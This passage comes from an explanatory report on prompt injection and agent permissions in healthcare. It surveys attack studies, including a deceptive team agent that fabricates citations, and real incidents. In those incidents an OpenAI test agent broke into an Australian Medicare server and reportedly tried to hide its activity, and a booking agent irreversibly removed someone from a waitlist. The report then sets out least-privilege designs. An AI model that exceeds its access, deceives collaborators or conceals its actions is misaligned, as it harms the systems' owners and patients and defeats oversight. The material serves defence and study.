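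Chen and colleagues describe privacy violations as comparatively hard to cause, which is true for most of the agents but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It made unnecessary use of personal information in 56.7% of indirect attacks and 93.3% of direct ones. Judging from the percentages, each type of harm had only about 24 to 30 tasks, so one task changes a rate by three or four percentage points. Chance can't easily explain differences as large as Sonnet's, but small differences between agents mean little.

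How the researchers selected attacks also affects every figure. Their automated attacker developed the attacks against an agent running on GPT-5.1, and the researchers kept those that worked, then used them unchanged on the other agents. An attacker who sends one untested letter could succeed less often than these rates suggest, and one who can practise on the hospital's own product could succeed more often.

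### A hostile member of a team

Some medical systems use several agents that discuss a case. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave 5,000 harmful medical requests to teams of five agents running on GPT-4o, then replaced one member with an agent instructed to mislead the others. It invented citations, fabricated data and falsely claimed that experts agreed. Another model scored the team's answers against the American Medical Association's ethical principles, with 90 as the best possible score.

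The damage depended on how the team communicated. When every member read from and wrote to a shared pool of messages, the average score for complete answers fell 9.6%, from 76.2 to 68.9. When members exchanged messages without a leader or a shared pool, it fell 2.7%, from 82.8 to 80.6, probably because they had more ways to get around the hostile member.

Longer discussion increased the harm that the hostile member did to teams with a leader. After three rounds of debate, these teams' scores had fallen by 18.7%. This is a problem for designers who add rounds of discussion to catch mistakes. Adding members reduced the harm. In the shared-pool team, the drop shrank from 13.4% with three agents to 8.4% with six.

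These drops don't measure how often attacks succeed, because a 9.6% fall in a score could reflect slightly worse answers to every request or terrible answers to a few. The researchers also started with a hostile agent in the team, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily an outsider could create one.

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests hostile text injected into medical cases that several copies of a model discuss as a team. On 100 exam-style cases, with MedGemma 27B as the model and no defence, the injection succeeded in 53.7% of cases against one team design and 44.9% against another. Discussion among the copies evidently doesn't guarantee that one of them will reject the hostile text.

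### Models released around mid-2026 and later

Newer models can resist familiar attacks well. *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on AgentDojo, a widely used set of general tasks for agents with tools. When the attacker pursued a fixed goal regardless of the user's request, fewer than 1% of single attempts succeeded against each model.

The researchers then chose goals close to the user's task, so that the attack produced a wrong version of what the user wanted. The table compares the results of one attempt with those of three.

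| Model | Fixed goal, 1 attempt | Fixed goal, 3 attempts | Incorrect result close to the task, 1 attempt | Incorrect result close to the task, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |

When the attacker's goal was close to the task but openly harmful, a single attempt succeeded in only 1.4% to 2.1% of cases. These models seem to have become good at detecting requests that are strange or plainly harmful, but they are worse at detecting ones that are merely wrong.

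The tasks weren't medical, but this result is especially worrying for healthcare. An attacker who wants a false allergy in a note, or a routine appointment in place of an urgent one, only needs the agent to do its normal work slightly wrong, whereas getting the referral agent to email out a thousand charts means making it do something unusual. A hospital that tested its agent with only the fixed goals could conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

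Attackers who made three attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once in 32.4% of cases, close to the 36% expected if each attempt were independent. These rates, too, cover only cases in which the agent reached the hostile text.

### Why nobody should average these rates

The figures above cannot be usefully averaged with the missed tumours and stolen conversations from the studies of images and web pages, because the studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues counted recommendations in a chat, Chen and colleagues counted completed actions in a simulated hospital, and MedSentry uses a score for ethics. A mean would also change whenever someone published another test of an old model.

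Even within one test, a small change in method can considerably affect the success rate. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes a task in which GPT-4o screens job applications. Attacks succeeded between 11% and 76% of the time, depending on the style of the hostile text. The most effective style falsely claimed authority. Without an attack, the model gave the result the attacker wanted 5% of the time.

The measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents on general tasks, reported that 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a model judged the records of each run, and 15.4% when a set of fixed rules was used instead. The same benchmark shows that an attack can do damage even when it fails. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when hostile text was present. At a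 clinic, a similar drop could leave some referrals unbooked.

An attack success rate also measures only what happens once someone has attempted an attack. The risk to a hospital also depends on how often people attack, whether their text reaches the assistant, what the assistant is permitted to do, and whether someone notices in time. A chatbot with no tools and no access to records may be less dangerous, even if 90% of attacks on it succeed, than the referral agent would be if only 2% did.

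The rates are more useful for comparing tests that differ in only one way, such as two models in the same framework facing the same attacks. Even one successful attack also shows that a failure is possible. To estimate how often attacks would succeed against its own agent, the clinic would have to test that agent, with its actual permissions, in a copy of its systems that contains no real patient data.

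The clinic could write 100 hostile letters and 100 harmless ones that otherwise match them. It would then count wrong notes, wrong bookings and messages to wrong addresses separately, and compare the two sets. If none of the hostile letters succeeded, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, assuming the attempts were independent. That limit applies only to letters like the ones the clinic wrote.

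## What has gone wrong in real health organisations?

Success rates from simulations don't measure how often assistants cause trouble in practice. A failure in a real health organisation can start with an attacker manipulating an assistant, a software fault or wrong setting, or an agent going beyond its task. Three incidents have fairly detailed public accounts: an uninvited transcription bot at an Ontario hospital, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare website. As far as anyone has reported, none involved an attacker.

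### A transcription bot at hospital rounds

On 23 September 2024, physicians at a hospital in Ontario held a video meeting to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined and recorded the meeting without notice. It then emailed a summary and access to the transcript to the people invited. The fullest account is *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the province's privacy regulator, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario.

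The bot got into the meeting through the personal calendar of a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. The hospital closed his work email account when he left, but he had used his personal address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed it. The recurring invitation was therefore still in his calendar in September 2024, when he installed Otter on his own device and gave it access to the calendar. Otter can find scheduled meetings, join them, transcribe them and share the results without any direct action by the user, according to the Canadian legal scholar Teresa Scassa in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*.

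Otter was working normally, so the cause was a wrong setting. The incident was possible because Otter had a meeting link, which few people would think of as permission to see patient data.

The transcript included seven patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Bettelheim reports that the bot emailed the summary to 65 people. The regulator's letter gives 65 only as the number of people on the recipient list. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 seemed to have left the hospital.

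The hospital never confirmed that Otter had deleted the recording. It told the former physician to ask Otter to delete it, but he didn't reply. More than a year after the meeting, the regulator was still telling the hospital to contact Otter directly.

The hospital also blocked Otter and similar tools on its premises and updated its training and AI policies. These measures are sensible, but they probably wouldn't have stopped this bot, because it belonged to someone who no longer worked there and presumably connected from outside the hospital's network. Removing his address from the invitation when he left would have stopped it. A meeting lobby, where the host has to admit each participant, would have let the host refuse the bot. The regulator recommended auditing how the hospital removes departing staff's access and requiring lobbies for any virtual meeting where patients are discussed.

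### Confidential emails in Copilot

Organisations can label an email "Confidential" and set data loss prevention rules, which restrict what software may do with labelled material. Copilot is supposed to leave such emails out of its answers. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that an error in Microsoft's code made Copilot Chat summarise them anyway when they were in a user's Drafts or Sent Items folder. The fault became known on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft began deploying a fix in early February.

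Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes Microsoft as saying that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". That could be true despite the fault, because customers' rules can remain in place while Copilot fails to apply them in two folders. The emails also came from the user's own drafts and sent messages, so the fault didn't let anyone read a colleague's mailbox.

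Microsoft's notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England. According to BBC News' *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*, part of the notice implied that the fault had affected the NHS. The NHS replied that the contents of any emails Copilot processed would stay with the people who wrote them, and that no patient information had been exposed. This is reassuring about disclosure to other people, but it leaves open whether Copilot processed labelled emails about patients.

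The fault could have made an attack more damaging. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak by then, but SearchLeak, the other data-theft flaw described earlier, may still have been open, because Microsoft didn't disclose it until June 2026. An attacker using SearchLeak might have been able to reach confidential drafts that Copilot should have ignored. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

Copilot's access to the whole mailbox made the fault possible. Customers had already set the right control, but it failed inside Microsoft's software, so it is harder to name one that would have stopped the fault. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends an additional setting, Restricted Content Discovery, which stops Copilot from finding selected sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. This is a useful second barrier for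 files, but the affected emails weren't in SharePoint.

A hospital could have prevented the problem only by keeping its most sensitive correspondence out of mailboxes that Copilot could search. It might have detected the fault early by regularly running a simple test: putting a labelled email containing a made-up phrase in each folder, then asking Copilot about the phrase.

NHS England's guidance, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, limits how much a fault like this can expose by saying that Copilot agents should not access patient record or triage systems. A copilot set up this way can still find patient details in email, but it can't open the whole record.

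### An outside agent on a Medicare website

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the site, had not deployed the agent or given it an account, whereas in the other two incidents an assistant used access that someone had validly granted.

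OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament in November. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics body. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare site.

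The agent found a way to run commands on the site's server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, created a small test file on the server, and retrieved statistics that were not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or login details, or had deleted anything. Bettelheim cites a claim by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that the agent appeared to try to hide its activity. The parts of OpenAI's notice quoted in Information Age don't mention this.

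The break-in took about an hour at most, but the public didn't hear about it for three months. The table gives the dates in Australian time. Some reports date the break-in to 18 June, which was the date in the United States at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the site between about 4 and 5 am. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after searching old test and training runs. |
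| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the flaw and took the site offline. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it publicly. |

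OpenAI knew about the break-in for about four weeks before it sent the email. The company said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the break-in "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. In September, the deputy prime minister had said that the agents' contact with three other sites appeared normal and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI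 agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another unauthorised access (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir*, 2026).

The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not begun a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which reports this answer, also states that the agent broke no current law. The police answer doesn't establish that, because it only explains why they hadn't investigated.

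Several government agencies carried out a rapid review, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia checked its own logs against OpenAI's notice, but the public still has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what the agent did.

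The agent needed only an internet connection and a flaw in an old public server. Services Australia could have prevented the break-in by fixing the server or retiring it earlier. OpenAI could have run the test on saved copies of web pages, as Qiu and colleagues did in their study of hostile pages. OpenAI's new alarm would have shortened the delay, but it might have gone off only after the agent had broken in.

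Strict permissions for a hospital's own assistants wouldn't help against an agent like this, because it doesn't use those assistants. A hospital with an old booking or statistics website could face the same problem even if it has never bought an AI product.

### Has anyone attacked a health organisation this way?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious prompt injection attack on a health organisation. Microsoft says it knows of no real attacks that used EchoLeak or SearchLeak, and the manipulation of Doctronic's chatbot was a test by a security company. In an article about the risks of hospital agents, Bettelheim describes two real incidents, the Ontario bot and the Medicare break-in, but mentions prompt injection only as a possibility.

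Attacks may be rare so far. Only 28% of the organisations in Imprivata's survey had agents in production, and criminals can still get into hospitals with stolen passwords, a more familiar method. But the lack of public cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because the public hears of one only if someone notices the harm, traces it to an assistant, finds the text that caused it, and publishes the explanation.

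Suppose a hostile letter makes the invented clinic's referral agent send a patient's chart to a stranger. The records system would log that the service account opened the chart, and the email system would log that the agent sent a message. Neither log would necessarily include what the model read before it acted. The clinic could store the full context window for every referral, but this would create a second collection of patient data to protect, so it might keep that data for only a few weeks or not at all. If the letter caused a false allergy entry instead, staff would probably assume that someone had made a mistake.

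Neither the Ontario hospital nor Services Australia discovered its incident through its own monitoring. The hospital found out because the bot emailed its summary to the people it had recorded, and Services Australia found out because OpenAI told it. An attacker would try to prevent both kinds of warning. The hostile email in EchoLeak, for example, included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it.

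A search of old records can also be very expensive. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian government sites. Both companies were looking for agents that had misbehaved during their own work, so these searches wouldn't necessarily find a hospital assistant that a stranger's letter had manipulated. Few hospitals could afford a search on this scale, even if they had kept the records.

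Public breach notices rarely explain how the breach happened. Organisations write them mainly to tell people which data was involved and what they can do about it. "Unauthorised access to an email account" could describe a stolen password or a manipulated copilot. The regulator's letter about the Ontario bot is unusually informative because it explains how the tool got in. AI companies may also know about incidents that the affected organisation doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that it was currently up to them whether to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

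Many attacks could have happened without any becoming public, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there have been 20 successful attacks on health organisations, and each had a 5% chance of being noticed, traced and published. If the cases are independent, the chance that none became public is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be about one in a million. Nobody has measured the real figure, so we can't tell from the lack of reports whether there have been no attacks or a few dozen.

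The lack of reports is better evidence against some attacks than others. A criminal who stole thousands of charts and demanded a ransom would have to reveal the theft, though not how they did it. Someone who changed a single allergy entry would have no reason to tell anyone.

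## What should an agent be permitted to do?

Nobody has measured how many attacks on health organisations go unreported, so the invented clinic can't know how often strangers will try to manipulate its referral agent. But it can limit the damage a successful attack could do. The agent's service account can currently open 200,000 charts, even though each letter it processes is about one patient.

The principle of least privilege is to give a person or program only the access needed for the current task. Security engineers applied it to staff and ordinary software long before language models, and American privacy law has a related "minimum necessary" rule for health data. The principle suits agents because it limits access even when the model fails to recognise an attack. For example, if the records system restricts an agent to one patient's chart, malicious instructions in a letter can't make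 the agent open another patient's chart.

### Excessive agency

OWASP, an open community of security specialists, publishes a ranked list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. This weakness usually comes from giving the system too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy.

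OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email, a task that only requires reading messages. The assistant has too many functions if its mail tool can also send messages, too many permissions if its login to the mail service allows sending, and too much autonomy if a message can go out before the user has checked it. Correcting any one of these faults would stop a hostile email from making the assistant forward the user's mail to an attacker.

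Excessive agency rose from sixth on OWASP's list in 2025 to third in 2026, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. For the new list, OWASP (2026) compared experts' opinions with data from thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose security company Zenity supports the project, says the opinions and the data agreed most clearly on this risk. The list covers all industries, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in hospitals.

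An agent can cause harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber agency, describes an AI assistant that was supposed to book classes at an Australian gym for its user. It booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. An agent that books appointments for patients could likewise remove someone from a cardiologist's waiting list if the scheduling system let it change other people's entries.

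### Three ways to log in

An agent can use a clinician's login. This is easy to set up, and the EHR automatically applies the clinician's access limits. But those limits may be loose, because hospitals often let staff open most charts in case of an emergency. Costello's ServiceNow test showed how an attacker can exploit agents that run with an administrator's access. The log also wrongly shows the clinician opening charts that the agent opened.

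A broad service account lets an agent work overnight with nobody logged in, and the log at least shows that software did the work. However, every task gets the same access, and the log doesn't show whom the agent was acting for. OWASP's examples of excessive permissions include a similar arrangement, in which a tool that should read one user's documents connects with an account that can open everyone's.

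The third option is to give the agent its own identity and delegate authority to it for one task. This usually relies on OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access without a user's password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request to prove what it may do. For the referral agent, it could work like this:

1. A letter arrives, and the clinic's intake software opens a task for it.
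2. A separate matching program finds the chart that fits the patient's name and date of birth. If it finds none or several, it passes the letter to staff.
3. The agent proves its own identity and requests a token for the task.
4. The authorisation server issues a token that covers this agent, this patient and a few permitted actions, and that expires after ten minutes.
5. The records system checks every request against the token and logs the agent, the task and the person responsible.

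Nobody at the clinic asks the agent to process a particular letter, so the clinic has to decide on whose behalf the agent works. A sensible choice is the referral clerk who would otherwise process the letters. The agent can't work on behalf of the sender, who has no rights in the clinic's systems.

This approach is still developing. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a demonstration project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The project would use existing standards to distinguish agents from people and link an agent's actions to the user who authorised them. The paper received more than 600 responses. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a later conference session, still describes the project as planned. None of the paper's three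 suggested uses is in healthcare.

Booth and colleagues also ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. The referral agent is an easy case because every letter leads to much the same steps. An agent that a physician could ask to "sort out this patient's discharge" would be much harder to restrict in advance.

### Access for one patient and one task

The agent, the person it works for and the task all have their own limits. The agent should be able to do only what all three allow:

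effective access = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means what the sets have in common. Suppose the agent is helping a referral clerk at the clinic process the letter about the woman with palpitations. The agent handles psychiatric referrals on other days, so its own permissions include access to psychotherapy notes.

| Request | Agent | Clerk | Task | Result |
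|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her medication list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another patient's medication list | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read her psychotherapy notes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Correct her phone number | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

Limiting the agent to the charts its task requires prevents the theft of other patients' charts. The clerk may open thousands of charts in a year, and the agent may need to as well, but this letter concerns only one patient.

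Ordinary software has to enforce the rule, because a manipulated model could ignore a rule in its system prompt. The clinic also has to set the task's limits before the agent starts work. Otherwise, the model could read hostile text and then request a wider task.

The rule checks one request at a time, so it can miss what several permitted answers reveal together. A clerk who may see appointments but not diagnoses could learn a diagnosis from an agent's summary of a year of visits to an HIV clinic. Booth and colleagues raise this problem as an open question.

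### How SMART on FHIR expresses these limits

SMART on FHIR is a set of rules for connecting apps to health records using OAuth tokens. HL7, the standards organisation responsible for FHIR, lists version 2.2.0 of the specification as current. In HL7's *SMART App Launch*, a scope has three parts: whose data the program may use, which type of data, and what it may do with it. The permitted actions are letters from "cruds" (create, read, update, delete and search) and must appear in that order.

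| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs` | Read and search one patient's allergies |
| `patient/*.rs` | Read and search all data about one patient |
| `user/*.cruds` | Read and change everything that the logged-in user can |
| `system/*.cruds` | Read and change everything that the server's policy allows this program |

The second and fourth scopes grant very different access, although they look similar. With `patient/*.rs`, a manipulated agent can read one patient's chart but can't change anything. With `system/*.cruds`, it may be able to read, alter and delete records throughout the organisation. The asterisk covers every type of data, including types the server adds later. If a hospital starts offering genetic results through the same connection, a program with an asterisk in its scope can read those too.

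It's easy to choose the wrong scope. One of the specification's own examples lists `patient/*.cruds` for reading all of a patient's data, but this scope also allows changes. The read-only scope is `patient/*.rs`.

A scope can't give a program more access than the underlying account has. If a user who can't open psychotherapy notes grants an app `user/*.cruds`, the app can't open them either. So SMART already applies part of the intersection rule, provided someone has set the underlying permissions carefully.

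These scopes may not be enough to limit the referral agent to one patient's records. A `patient/` scope relies on the EHR to identify the patient when it starts the app, usually because a clinician has that patient's chart open or a user selects it. Programs that run without a user normally get `system/` scopes. The syntax allows extra conditions that might limit such a scope to one patient, but HL7 doesn't yet require support for any particular condition.

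The clinic could solve this with a gateway, a small program between the agent and the records. The gateway holds the login to the 200,000 charts and passes on only requests that concern the patient in the current task. This is safer because the gateway follows fixed rules, while the agent follows instructions in strangers' letters. The gateway still has to check every value in the agent's requests, which the HealthLake connector failed to do.

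The software that passes messages between hospital systems has broad access, and HL7 defends broad access for agents as consistent with this common practice. But that software follows fixed rules, so instructions in a referral letter can't make it do something else.

### Time limits, drafts and approved recipients

Short-lived credentials limit what someone can do with a stolen token. Sean Kelly of the vendor Imprivata told Bettelheim that health systems should consider a "moat of credentials" that lets an agent do a task only for a specified time. But a ten-minute token won't stop a hostile letter that takes effect in ten seconds. Short expiry times also achieve little if the agent has SMART's `offline_access` scope, which lets it replace expired tokens after the user has logged off.

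The clinic can also let an agent draft entries without letting it commit them to the official record. Goh and colleagues describe a discharge assistant that writes instructions and prepares medication changes, but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list or places a referral. SMART's five letters don't distinguish a draft from a signed entry, so the EHR or the gateway has to make that distinction. It should also hide unapproved drafts from other assistants, or a copilot could repeat a false allergy before anyone has reviewed it.

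The clinic can restrict outbound channels to a fixed list of recipients, such as the patient's own portal account and the addresses of practices that staff have checked. Text in the letter must not be able to add recipients. If an agent needs the web, its list should contain exact addresses and exclude any service that fetches content from elsewhere. Both Copilot attacks got data out through approved Microsoft addresses that fetched content in this way.

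Limiting how many charts the agent can open each hour reduces the damage if other controls fail. Suppose the clinic receives about 15 letters an hour and allows the agent 20 charts an hour. Someone who controlled the old service account would need 10,000 hours, more than a year, to open all 200,000 charts. The limit should count charts, not requests, because one search can return many patients. OWASP classes such limits as a way to reduce damage, not prevent it. An attacker could still take 480 charts a day, and the limit would not stop a single false entry.

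### An owner for every agent

A clinic can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory that lists each agent's purpose, login, tools, permitted recipients and expiry date, and names a person who can switch the agent off. When that person leaves, someone else has to take over the agent or shut it down. The Ontario hospital's trouble with Otter began with a calendar invitation that nobody had cancelled after a physician left.

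The clinic should also check the inventory regularly against what each agent can actually do. OWASP warns that developers sometimes try out a tool, choose a better one and leave the first connected. The inventory should include the version of each outside tool, because, as Kearns points out, a list of permitted tools doesn't show when a permitted tool's behavior has changed.

### The referral agent with new permissions

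Suppose the clinic's old service account could also change the structured allergy list. The table shows each tool's access before and after the clinic rebuilds its agent, and how the rebuild affects the two attacks from the faxed letter.

| Tool | Before | After | Theft of other patients' charts | False penicillin allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for charts | Any of 200,000 patients | No search; the matching program supplies one chart | Stopped | Not stopped |
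| Read charts | Everything in any chart | The referred patient's diagnoses, medicines, allergies and heart tests, for ten minutes | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Write notes | Notes and lists in any chart | A draft note in the referred patient's chart; no access to the allergy list | Not stopped | Kept out of the allergy list, but not out of the draft |
| Book appointments | Create, move or cancel any appointment | Create one cardiology appointment for this patient | No effect | No effect |
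| Send messages | Any text to any address | A fixed message with the appointment time, to the patient and a practice on the clinic's list | Stopped | No effect |

The agent can now reach one chart instead of 200,000. The gateway enforces the limits on searching and reading, so a flaw in the gateway could defeat both. The limit on messages would still prevent the agent from sending out other patients' data. If the attacker impersonates a real practice, the confirmation goes to that practice, which might phone to ask about a patient it never referred.

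An attacker can still choose which chart the agent opens by naming a patient in the letter. A hundred letters, each naming a different real patient, would make it open a hundred charts, one at a time. The agent could not send the charts' contents to the attacker, but it could write a false draft in each one.

The booking limit stops neither attack, but it is still worthwhile because it prevents a hostile letter from cancelling other people's appointments. The letter could still result in an unnecessary appointment, or one that is too late, for the patient it concerns.

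### What narrower access costs

Tight permissions will sometimes block legitimate work, such as handling a letter that uses a patient's former surname or one about a mother and her newborn, who have separate charts. A new practice won't be on the approved list, so staff have to check it before the agent can reply. After a fax failure, 60 delayed letters might arrive at once and reach the hourly limit, and an urgent referral could then wait for hours unless staff take over.

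Missing data can be more dangerous than an error message. Under SMART, a server may answer a search normally but leave out records that the program isn't allowed to see. An agent without access to part of the allergy data could receive an incomplete list and write that the patient has no other allergies. The clinic should test what the agent writes when data is missing, and have the agent report which records it searched.

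A list of named data types has to change whenever the work does, so the asterisk is tempting because it never needs updating. Detailed scopes can also become too long for some systems to handle. HL7 notes that some current web servers accept only 8 kilobytes of data in a request's header, which carries the token.

Some products offer only coarse permissions. *Scopes and Access*, documentation from the health data vendor Health Gorilla, uses the older scope names ending in `.read` and `.write`. It describes `.write` as permission to create or update data, but under SMART's current rules `.write` also permits deletion, so a customer should ask which applies. SMART's newer scope syntax can also be too broad. An app that needs to add blood pressure readings may get `patient/Observation.c`, which lets it add any kind of observation, including laboratory results.

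A scope can be narrowed to one category, such as laboratory results. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* warns that the narrowed scope still covers every record in that category, including records that also belong to another category. The server may also grant a different scope from the one the app requested. In HL7's example, an app asks for access to a patient's allergies and receives permission to read and change everything about that patient. The clinic therefore has to check the scope the server granted, and may need the gateway to impose limits that the EHR doesn't offer.

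These problems are easier to manage if the clinic starts small. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), with international partners, advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. The clinic could begin with one specialty and find out which refusals were mistakes.

### Kearns's test of a redesigned medical application

Kearns measured the effect of narrowing an agent's access. His application for Covid-19 and other medical reports, built with the commercial development tool Mendix, originally gave a single agent every tool and all the data. The software built the agent's prompts from copies of records held in the user's browser, which bypassed the database's access controls. The agent also kept one conversation across requests, so an attack in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report.

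The redesign divided the work among four agents. One chose which of the others to use and saw no patient data, one found the patient's record, one compared X-rays and one wrote the report. Each could call only the tools on its own list, and ordinary software blocked and logged any other call. The application built its prompts on the server, and each agent started afresh for every request. Kearns also added a check on the agents' output and a filter that looked for hostile text in the report request and the visit's text fields.

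Kearns generated 400 reports with each design and ran 500 attacks, using synthetic patient records and five small models. The redesign reduced the success rate of attacks through retrieved X-ray records from 31% to 10%, and of attacks through free-text fields from 42% to 25%. Attacks that altered a user's request on its way to the server had succeeded 59% of the time in the original design. The redesign doesn't use that part of the request to build prompts, so he treated these attacks as blocked and didn't test them.

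The attacker's aim made a large difference. The next table counts successes for the first two routes.

| Attacker's aim | Attempts per design | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 result through a free-text field | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Change the Covid-19 result through a retrieved record | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
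| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 10 | 0 |

The success rate of attacks on anything outside the report's normal purpose fell from 21.7% to 2.5%. The three attacks that still succeeded disclosed technical details such as the system prompt, and none disclosed a patient's record. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still attempted the forbidden call and the software blocked it. This is the study's best evidence for enforcing permissions outside the model.

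In ordinary work, the share of accurate reports also rose, from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a smaller job. Reports took longer, by a median of 5 to 72 seconds depending on the model and type of report. The cost per report rose by at most 20% for four of the five models, and by 51% for the fifth model's Covid-19 reports.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from least privilege. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded before. The tool lists account for six and the filter for at most six, but Kearns couldn't attribute the other 31 to any particular change. He wrote and scored all the attacks himself, ran each once per model and design, and didn't try new attacks adapted to the finished defences. He grouped the attacks by aim only after seeing the results.

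Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 result. The agent that wrote the report had to read the clinical notes and state a result, so an attacker could change the result without using any forbidden data or tool. Two attacks that posed as physicians' notes worked on every model in both designs.

The false penicillin allergy works the same way. The rebuilt referral agent opens the right patient's chart, reads the letter and writes a draft note, all within its permissions. If a clerk approves the draft without checking the allergy, it enters the record.

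Kearns suggested but didn't test having ordinary software insert results from trusted sources after the model has finished, so that the model can't change them. The clinic could copy allergies into each note from its own list and flag any that appear only in the letter. But the referring practice may know about a genuine allergy that the clinic hasn't recorded, so someone would still have to check flagged allergies with the practice or the patient.

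## How can a system be built so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions?

The clinic's rebuilt referral agent can open only one chart and send only one fixed message, but its model still decides which tools to use after reading a stranger's letter. Developers can take that decision away from the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that could harm the system or its surroundings. At the clinic, consequential actions include sending a message, booking an appointment and writing in a chart. The principle also covers the model's answers, which can leak data or mislead the next assistant that reads them.

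Developers who follow this principle give up some flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, so they recommend building agents for specific jobs.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, which developers can combine. The simplest is the action selector, in which the model only picks an entry from a fixed list. Given the message "I'm nearly out of tablets", a portal chatbot could choose between requesting a renewal, showing the next appointment, and forwarding the message to a nurse. Ordinary software carries out the action and shows the patient the result. The model never sees that result, so hostile text in a chart can't affect the model. The patient's own words can still lead it to pick the wrong action, and a request that the developers didn't foresee gets no useful answer.

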